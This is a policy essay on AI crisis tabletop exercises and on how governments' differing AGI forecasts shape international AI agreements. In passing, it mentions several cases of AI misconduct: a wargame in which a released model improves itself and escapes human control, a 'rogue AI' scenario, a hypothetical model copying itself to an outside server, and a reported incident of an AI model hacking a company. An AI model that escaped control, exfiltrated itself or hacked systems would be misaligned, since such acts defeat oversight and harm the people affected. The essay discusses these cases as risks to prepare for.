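RAND's European branch, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, has run exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes these exercises, in which 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet members. The organisers based them on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so they are one of the few known cases of officials using that report to practise making decisions.

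In the first turn, criminals are using an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed and damaging a company it considered a strategic asset. The officials also could not test the model independently, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks.

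In the second turn, a competitor's model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards, and anyone can download it. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer is now useless. An official who had planned only for a cooperative national company would learn within two hours that the plan could fail.

The officials wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance, a review of how exposed critical systems were, and independent technical staff. They also found that international negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun. These responses are better evidence of what preparation is missing than most of RAND's American sessions provide, because serving officials are more likely to know which powers their governments have.

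*Red Kraken*, an account by CSIS, the think tank that ran the exercise, describes how members of two US House committees met in Washington on July 21, 2026, and played the American government in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. An AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and AI systems used in logistics. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The politicians spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It later moved to logistics software that the politicians had left undefended.

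The rules would have produced much the same result with any competent attacker, though CSIS takes the result as a demonstration of how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. Suppose each side has 20 tokens. The defenders put two on each of the ten targets, and the attacker, who moves second, puts five on each of four targets. The attacker wins those four and the defenders win none. Finding that strategy requires no knowledge of Chinese doctrine. The exercise may still have taught the politicians that commercial software can be as important as docks and railways.

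Other governments have rehearsed related crises or plan to. The Canadian scenario workshop described earlier included officials. A cybersecurity group of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, completed a simulation of a cyberattack across its member countries on May 18, 2026. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said in October that the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks to finance, but EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that officials had not set a date. According to the Italian news agency Radiocor's *G7*, the official communiqué said only that ministers and central bankers had discussed cyber risks from advanced AI and how to strengthen their collective preparedness.

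Exercises involving the most senior officials may be secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, began planning for AGI with several departments in 2022. He told TIME (*The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*) that officials met in the White House Situation Room and played American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

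Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also rehearsed for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack, according to an Axios report summarised in Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026). A company preparing for a backlash has reasons to control what the public learns, but a government in the same crisis needs the company's information immediately. If companies and governments rehearse separately, they won't discover this conflict until a real emergency.

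### Which gaps recur

| Exercise | What players struggled to judge | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Whether claims about AGI were true | Government staff who understand advanced AI, and an agreed way to work with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | Who was attacking | Fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, targeted shutdowns, a response plan |
| Viral Uplift | How much AI adds to biological threats | Disease surveillance, monitoring of who is acquiring weapons |
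| European exercises | Whether the attacks were a national crisis | Agreed thresholds, independent testing, a review of cyberdefences |

The most consistent finding is the need for technical analysis. Players needed it to judge a company's claim, trace an attack, estimate a biological threat or check a developer's assurances. Experts who disagree about AI timelines also recommend hiring technical staff, and the exercises add a practical reason to do so, since a government without such staff can't tell which crisis it is in.

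Attribution was central to "Robot Insurgency" but much less so in the other exercises. In the European exercises, everyone knew that criminals were misusing FlowGPT. A government that had played only "Robot Insurgency" might therefore spend too much on identifying attackers and too little on the other gaps.

Nearly every group also wanted plans written beforehand. This finding is plausible, but the exercise format encourages it. RAND's note-takers look for capabilities and playbooks, and they record those a discussion implies as well as those the players ask for, so a report based on their notes was likely to recommend both. The European evidence is more specific, since Shamir and colleagues describe officials losing time because they had no threshold.

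### Games designed to warn

Researchers began developing Intelligence Rising, another well-known game, in 2018. It started as unstructured role-play and later acquired rules and an online version. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which reports what the game's facilitators learned from running it, describes the game as a way to explore possible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks.

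These purposes can conflict, as TIME's account of a session in Paris shows. The players were 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Research breakthroughs then put human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team spent anything on safety research that turn, and the moderator warned that a catastrophe was only a matter of time. In 2027 one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity.

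TIME notes that the game's rules are based on its designers' view that very powerful AI is a few years away and probably dangerous, so the ending isn't evidence that a race would lead to extinction. The players' decision to spend nothing on safety is more informative because the rules didn't force it, but they were 12 people playing for an afternoon with nothing to lose. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, wanted them to leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong, and a frightening game may do that well even if its assumptions are wrong.

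The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*. Players can suggest moves that a scenario's writers have overlooked. But if the game starts from the writers' own expectations about AI, an outcome similar to the scenario doesn't independently confirm it.

### What an exercise can and can't show

A single exercise can reveal that a government lacks a power it may need. If experienced officials don't know who could order a data centre to shut down, a government lawyer can check the next day. If no one has that authority, the gap is real even if the scenario was unrealistic. Exercises can also expose two agencies that each expect the other to act, or a decision that takes longer than the crisis allows.

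Tabletop exercises are much worse at showing how often something would happen. All four "Robot Insurgency" groups said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI. But even if only 47% of such groups would say this, all four groups in a set of four would still do so about 5% of the time. The groups also weren't fully independent, since they all worked through nearly the same scenario.

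The players also differed from the people who would make the real decisions. Of the 50 players across the four sessions, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. More experienced players included former deputy secretaries and serving officials from several departments. But nobody faced an election, an angry president or a risk of starting a war, and RAND asked for only light role-play. The results are therefore better evidence of which questions leaders would ask than of what they would decide.

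How the organisers chose players probably influenced the findings as well. RAND started with offices involved in AI policy, added agencies with national security duties, and then invited people whom earlier invitees recommended or who had shown an interest in AI. These people are more likely than most officials to take AGI seriously and to want the government to employ more AI specialists. Running the same session with budget officials who doubt that AGI is close would be a useful check.

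An exercise also gives no evidence of how likely its crisis is. RAND's researchers emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how it would happen. Players may still leave thinking the danger is greater. A minister who plays a single AI exercise could also come to favour spending on whatever was useful in it, as the infrastructure experts in the field experiments did. Playing several very different scenarios, including one in which AI progresses slowly, would reduce the problem.

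Funders and hosts have interests too. The donors who support RAND's AGI centre include Open Philanthropy, Longview and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, all long concerned about catastrophic AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but they can still affect which subjects get studied by funding exercises on AGI. CSIS has a clearer conflict of interest. After its session with the House members, it urged Congress to fund more such games and to work with think tanks "like CSIS" on using them to test bills.

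### Contingency plans or rules made in advance

Smith and colleagues at RAND argue that AGI's effects could be so large and are so hard to foresee in detail that the US government probably can't deal with them mainly through rules made beforehand. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they think the government should prepare contingency plans and build the capabilities to carry them out.

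Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that international agreements may advance quickly only after a crisis has made inaction too harmful. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) also points out that some ideas that seem infeasible today will look obviously right in hindsight. Congress has been slow to pass even measures that experts with opposite views support, but plans can be prepared in advance without a majority, and little is lost by preparing them if AI progresses slowly.

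The exercises themselves show a limit of contingency planning, which is that some plans depend on rules made in advance. Some players in "Robot Insurgency" thought that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into robots and other machines. Manufacturers would have to install these switches years before an attack, since they couldn't be added to millions of products once it had started, and many would do so only if a law required it. European officials wanted developers to share more information. A government can require this as a condition of funding and contracts, but only if it sets the condition beforehand.

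Relying on crises also lets the first crisis determine the policy. The same players would have confronted China or worked with it, depending on who had attacked. If the first serious AI disaster is a Chinese cyberattack, the United States might respond by speeding up its own AI development, and then be less able to cooperate with China if a rogue AI appeared a year later. In the second turn of "Robot Insurgency", many players doubted that any response would work. A government that takes their doubt seriously has a reason to spend more on prevention.

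Governments should write contingency plans for decisions they can make during a crisis, and legislate early for anything companies must build, disclose or be able to switch off. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* makes a similar point, that the tools and plans needed in a crisis must exist long before it arrives.

### Whether exercises have changed policy

There is little public evidence that an AI exercise has changed a plan, a budget or a law. RAND's page about its games describes their purpose but gives no example of a policy they changed. This is weak evidence that the exercises failed, since governments rarely publish crisis plans and most of these exercises are less than two years old.

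CSIS linked its exercise to two bills that would fund cybersecurity for states and cities. It recommended both and said that one could address problems that emerged during the game. At least one of the bills was already before Congress when the politicians played, so the exercise may have won that bill some support but didn't produce the idea for it.

A government may also lose the lessons of an exercise at the next election if they stay with the people who took part. Sullivan came to take the worst AI risks very seriously while in office, although TIME doesn't connect this with the exercises. The next administration didn't share that view.

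A government may not act on the lessons from an exercise even if it writes them down. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016 but had not completed most of the resulting recommendations when Covid-19 arrived.

Organisers could learn much more about what their exercises achieve. RAND planned to repeat "Robot Insurgency" with players who have better tools, such as the ability to identify the attacker quickly, to see whether the tools help. That would test the recommendations, but only within the game. To test whether an exercise leads to real changes, governments could make a named official responsible for each missing power or plan it reveals, then publish how many gaps remain a year later. Germany, the Netherlands and France could start with the thresholds their own officials said were missing.

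## What different countries expect from AI, and the effect on joint policy

All four groups that played RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise thought the United States would need China's cooperation against a rogue AI. Governments would have to arrange much of that cooperation in advance, and they are less likely to do so if they expect different things from AI. Few governments have given a firm date for when they expect AGI, so outsiders have to infer their expectations from speeches, plans and budgets, which often conflict.

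### The United States and China

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 treats AI as a race that the United States has to win, mainly by building data centres, exporting American technology and removing regulation. A month later, two of President Trump's AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, publicly dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

Trump's own language has since become much grander. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). That month he also ordered federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence", and his science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). In December, some agencies were still using "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence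 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

Superintelligence normally means AI that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. If American officials also use the word for today's chatbots, their statements no longer show whether they expect a take-off. An international agreement that applied "once superintelligence exists" would already apply under that usage.

Congress treats AGI as a possibility worth some staff time. The Pentagon's committee on AI futures must report by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must plan for AGI, but the law doesn't define the term, according to Lawfare. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon.

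China's official plans are mostly about getting people to use AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and the five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues it. These targets suit a future in which AI progresses steadily and adoption is the hard part. The government has also put money into the industry, including through a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) set up in January 2025.

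China's leaders seldom mention AGI, though the Politburo called for attention to it in April 2023. Chinese company heads are bolder: Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years, and Eddie Wu of Alibaba called it a certainty in September 2025 and said the real goal was superintelligence. A foreign official could conclude either that Beijing expects slow progress or that it expects a take-off and prefers to keep quiet about it, since the published plans are consistent with both.

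### A European forecast and its critics

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made an unusually specific forecast for a senior politician. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected it to do so in 2026.

More than 70 AI scientists signed a letter asking the EU Commission President to retract her forecast about AI, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. By November the letter had over 200 signatures, as Shrishak and Birhane (2025) note in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. According to the letter, reproduced on the blog *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the Commission disclosed after a long process that the forecast relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman,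 who then headed Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories called these statements marketing.

The letter's criticism of the sourcing was right. All three men ran companies that attracted investment when people expected AI to improve quickly, and the Commission could have asked someone else. But the forecast now looks more plausible than the letter implied. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is too vague to score, but in 2026 AI solved major open problems in mathematics. Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, described earlier, found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while AI experts had underestimated progress.

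Von der Leyen's argument also depended less on the forecast than the dispute suggests. In the passage quoted in *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, she went on to say that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next EU budget, so the budget had to allow a fast response. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 could also support a flexible budget.

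The EU does not seem to be spending as if human-level AI were a year away. Its AI Office has €46 million, compared with £100 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, according to RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI*. That is about 10 cents per EU resident and £1.45 per UK resident. The Commission has a far more ambitious plan for computing power, which is to mobilise €20 billion for a handful of very large AI data centres. Europe now hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

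Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that the EU is underprepared for AGI, which they consider it plausible will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. They find Europe weak on all three of their criteria: its governments' ability to follow progress at the frontier, its leverage over the companies and countries that make AI, and the coherence of its strategies. European models trail the best by six to twelve months, and EU and national policies are fragmented.

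Negele and colleagues propose that von der Leyen commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", which a small team would write within about six months. They want its lead author to have technical credibility and political standing, to present the report to the heads of government, and to be explicit about uncertainty. The report could give 27 governments a common account of the evidence, which they lack, but it would also give them a reason to wait. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* takes a quicker approach and proposes 20 policy options that the Centre says perform well in all five of its scenarios for Europe.

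### Britain, India and the middle powers

The UK has published five scenarios without odds and funded one of the world's larger government teams for testing AI. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards", and plans to make "AI for good" the main theme when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

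India seems more worried about missing out. Its government has committed roughly $1.2 billion over five years to a national AI programme, much of it for computing power, and said in its November 2025 guidelines that a separate AI law was not yet needed. This policy is sensible under slow or continuing progress but much riskier in a take-off.

Other middle powers now talk as if a take-off is a serious possibility. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the UN that AI is the most consequential technology in human history. According to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), he and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a two-page paper suggesting a global supervisory regime. Canada's Mark Carney has proposed an international "technology stability" body. France is hedging, with Emmanuel Macron urging every region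 to build its own computing power and language models and to develop the ability to audit AI independently (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

### What surveys add

Nobody seems to have asked officials in different countries when they expect AGI. The nearest evidence is from AI researchers, 352 of whom responded to the first survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2016. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. Both groups had published at the same conferences, so they presumably knew much the same research. Their forecasts have probably changed since, but the gap shows that people with similar expertise from different parts of the world can differ by decades.

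Public surveys measure how people feel about AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans and a median of 34% across all the countries. Pew did not survey China, but in a 2024 Ipsos poll 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos recruits online, so its Chinese sample over-represents educated city dwellers.

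An American who is worried about AI may expect it to advance quickly, or to advance slowly and spread misinformation. These polls don't distinguish between these expectations, so they are poor evidence of what a country expects. They do suggest that an American president would face less public resistance to a joint limit on AI than Trump's speeches imply.

### How different forecasts block an agreement

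Suppose two states are considering a joint limit on the most advanced AI that would cost each of them 10 in lost growth but save each of them 50 in damage if a take-off happens. Signing is worthwhile for a state that puts the chance of take-off above 20%. State A puts it at 5% and State B at 40%, so A refuses and there is no agreement.

| Agreement | Expected gain for State A | Expected gain for State B |
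|---|---|---|
| Limit that starts now | −7.5 | +10 |
| Limit that starts only when a take-off begins | +1 | +8 |

The second row assumes that a late limit saves only 30 and loses nothing if there is no take-off. State B would prefer to start now, but each state expects to gain from the late limit, so both can sign.

Even if states agreed that a take-off was likely, they might not agree on a joint policy, because each might respond by racing or by seeking a halt. A study described in a RAND newsletter treats the US–Chinese race to AGI as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races for fear of falling behind. Cooperation becomes possible if both decide that the dangers outweigh the advantage of being first.

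Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state that races alone gains 40 and its rival loses 40. If both race, neither gains a lead. Each racer also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both states would lose 100. Whatever its rival does, a state improves its position by 40 by racing and adds only 10 to its own expected losses, so both race and each expects to lose 20. If both held back, neither would lose anything. If each racer instead added 50 points to the chance of disaster, each state would hold back even if the other raced. Two governments with the same forecast of AI progress could therefore want opposite things because they disagree about the danger.

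Each state may also suspect that the other's forecast is a bargaining tactic. If American officials warned of an imminent take-off and proposed a mutual slowdown, Chinese officials might suspect them of trying to preserve the American lead, while American officials might suspect that the same proposal from China was meant to give it time to catch up.

Suppose a sincerely frightened state would propose a slowdown 90% of the time, and a state that only wanted an advantage would do so 60% of the time. A rival that began with even odds would then think the proposal 60% likely to be sincere, which is hardly enough to stake national security on. An offer to open its laboratories to inspectors would be more convincing. If the frightened state would do that 60% of the time and the state seeking an advantage only 10%, a rival starting from the same even odds would put the chance of sincerity at 86%.

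The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen similarly gave little weight to statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman because they knew that these company heads could profit from short timelines.

### What governments signed in 2026

Governments can avoid arguing over forecasts by agreeing on a range of scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. A government that expects a plateau and one that expects a take-off can both endorse the range, because it includes both outcomes. Neither has to admit that the other may be right, and each can then base its domestic policy on the part of the range it expects.

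The Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the three scenarios and concludes that developers, researchers and policymakers should adopt appropriate risk management practices. Hardly any government would disagree with that, whichever scenario it expected.

The report left out the odds, but it still did not win everyone's support. China and the UK were among its backers, but TIME reported in February that the United States, which had supported the first edition in 2025, had declined to back it. The report did not commit its backers to any policy or forecast, so a disagreement about timelines probably does not explain the refusal.

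The United States did join China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing the declaration of that month's AI summit in New Delhi. The declaration is voluntary, deals mostly with spreading AI's benefits, and does not limit what anyone may build. At the previous summit, in Paris, the United States and the UK had refused to sign.

Washington and Beijing have made a little more progress with each other. They agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a September summit in Washington, they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

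China and the United States published different versions of their AI deal. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term. Each government could describe the deal in its own terms because it did not define the technology.

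Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But which incidents officials consider serious depends on how fast they expect AI to advance. If an unreleased model copied itself to an outside server, an official who expected a take-off would call Beijing that night, while one who expected slow progress might treat it as an embarrassing bug and tell nobody.

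The agreement on military AI has a similar gap. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

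These deals were possible partly because they are useful in every scenario. Current models already cause incidents, so a hotline has some value even if AI progress stops now. A hotline with a defined purpose is therefore a plausible low-regret measure.

In September, a group of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for much more. Their call, published by the Dutch government, includes mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They warned that AI could outpace people's ability to control it (AFP, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China took part (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). This is the most demanding proposal, and the agreements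 that do include both leading powers require very little of them.

### Do interests matter more than forecasts?

A simpler explanation is that governments want what suits them and choose their forecasts accordingly. The 21 countries have few companies at the frontier, so mandatory testing would burden them little and give them some influence over American and Chinese firms. The United States has the most to lose, and Western leaders and their aides told Zeff and colleagues that they thought Washington was reluctant to address the risks of a technology driving its stock market and economic growth. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the May summit had left strategic competition between the US and China unchanged.

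Trump's position is hard to explain by forecasts of capability alone. He expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution, yet he told the UN that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile on their way to the Security Council to ask for oversight. Trump seems to agree with them about how powerful AI will be but not about how dangerous it is. He compared warnings about AI to predictions that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein points out that the 2018 UN report Trump was referring to made no such prediction.

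In the example of the two racing states, Trump's position amounts to estimating that each racer adds little to the chance of disaster. A country in the lead has an obvious motive to reach that estimate. Bessent likewise argues that staying ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

However, a government needs some forecast of AI progress to work out its interest in a treaty. If AI levels off, a lead of several months is a modest commercial advantage, and a country would lose little by giving some of it up for safety. But the same lead could decide who holds power if a take-off is coming.

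Evidence of danger also appears to have changed what some governments do. Ahead of the General Assembly, a UN scientific panel published a brief on the OpenAI hacking incident. According to Borenstein, the panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The Security Council then took up AI, and the chief executive of Hugging Face, an AI firm that the OpenAI model had hacked, was among those due to speak. The danger had become more credible in those few months, while the interests of Norway and Canada had not changed much.

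Countries' interests probably explain better than their expectations of danger which of them want binding rules, though those expectations help explain when they start pushing for them. Separating the two influences is hard without two countries that have the same interests but different expectations. The closest case is the United States under different presidents, where policy on AI risk changed sharply in 2025. That comparison is weak because presidents also disagree about what the national interest is.

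An agreement can be worth having even if it leaves the rivalry intact. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can benefit from AI while keeping control over their lives only if relations between competing powers are stable enough. Rivals can pursue that stability even if they disagree about how AI will develop.

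### Agreeing without a common forecast

A sceptic can sign a conditional commitment, like the one in the second row of the table above, because they expect never to have to act on it. Between states, such a commitment has two weaknesses. A limit that starts when a take-off begins may start too late, for the reasons given in the discussion of lead times. Each government could also deny that the condition had been met, just as companies have reinterpreted their own thresholds. The states would therefore have to do the slow work beforehand, such as agreeing on inspections and passing the necessary laws, and have an outside party declare when the condition had been met.

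They would also need to watch the same signposts. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the General Assembly that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks. The United States and China could do this through their existing channel if they had a list of incidents that each side must report. A reasonable start would be the three kinds of event that Gomez and colleagues want escalated immediately, which include the theft of a model's weights. Reporting these events doesn't require a view on when AGI will arrive.

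Joint evaluation would give governments some of the facts they now argue about. Governments that run the same test on the same model can agree on what it can do now, even if they disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2030. AI safety institutes from several countries have tested models together since 2024, but China does not belong to their network. Secrecy is the obstacle to joint testing between rivals, because a country that tests a rival's model may learn how to copy it. Rival countries could instead each run agreed tests on their own models and exchange the results, with occasional checks by observers from a third country. Either side could cheat by leaving out its best model, so the exchange would work better for incidents and published models than for secret ones.

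Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could agree on which AI incidents each side must report, and within how many hours, without discussing forecasts of AI capabilities.
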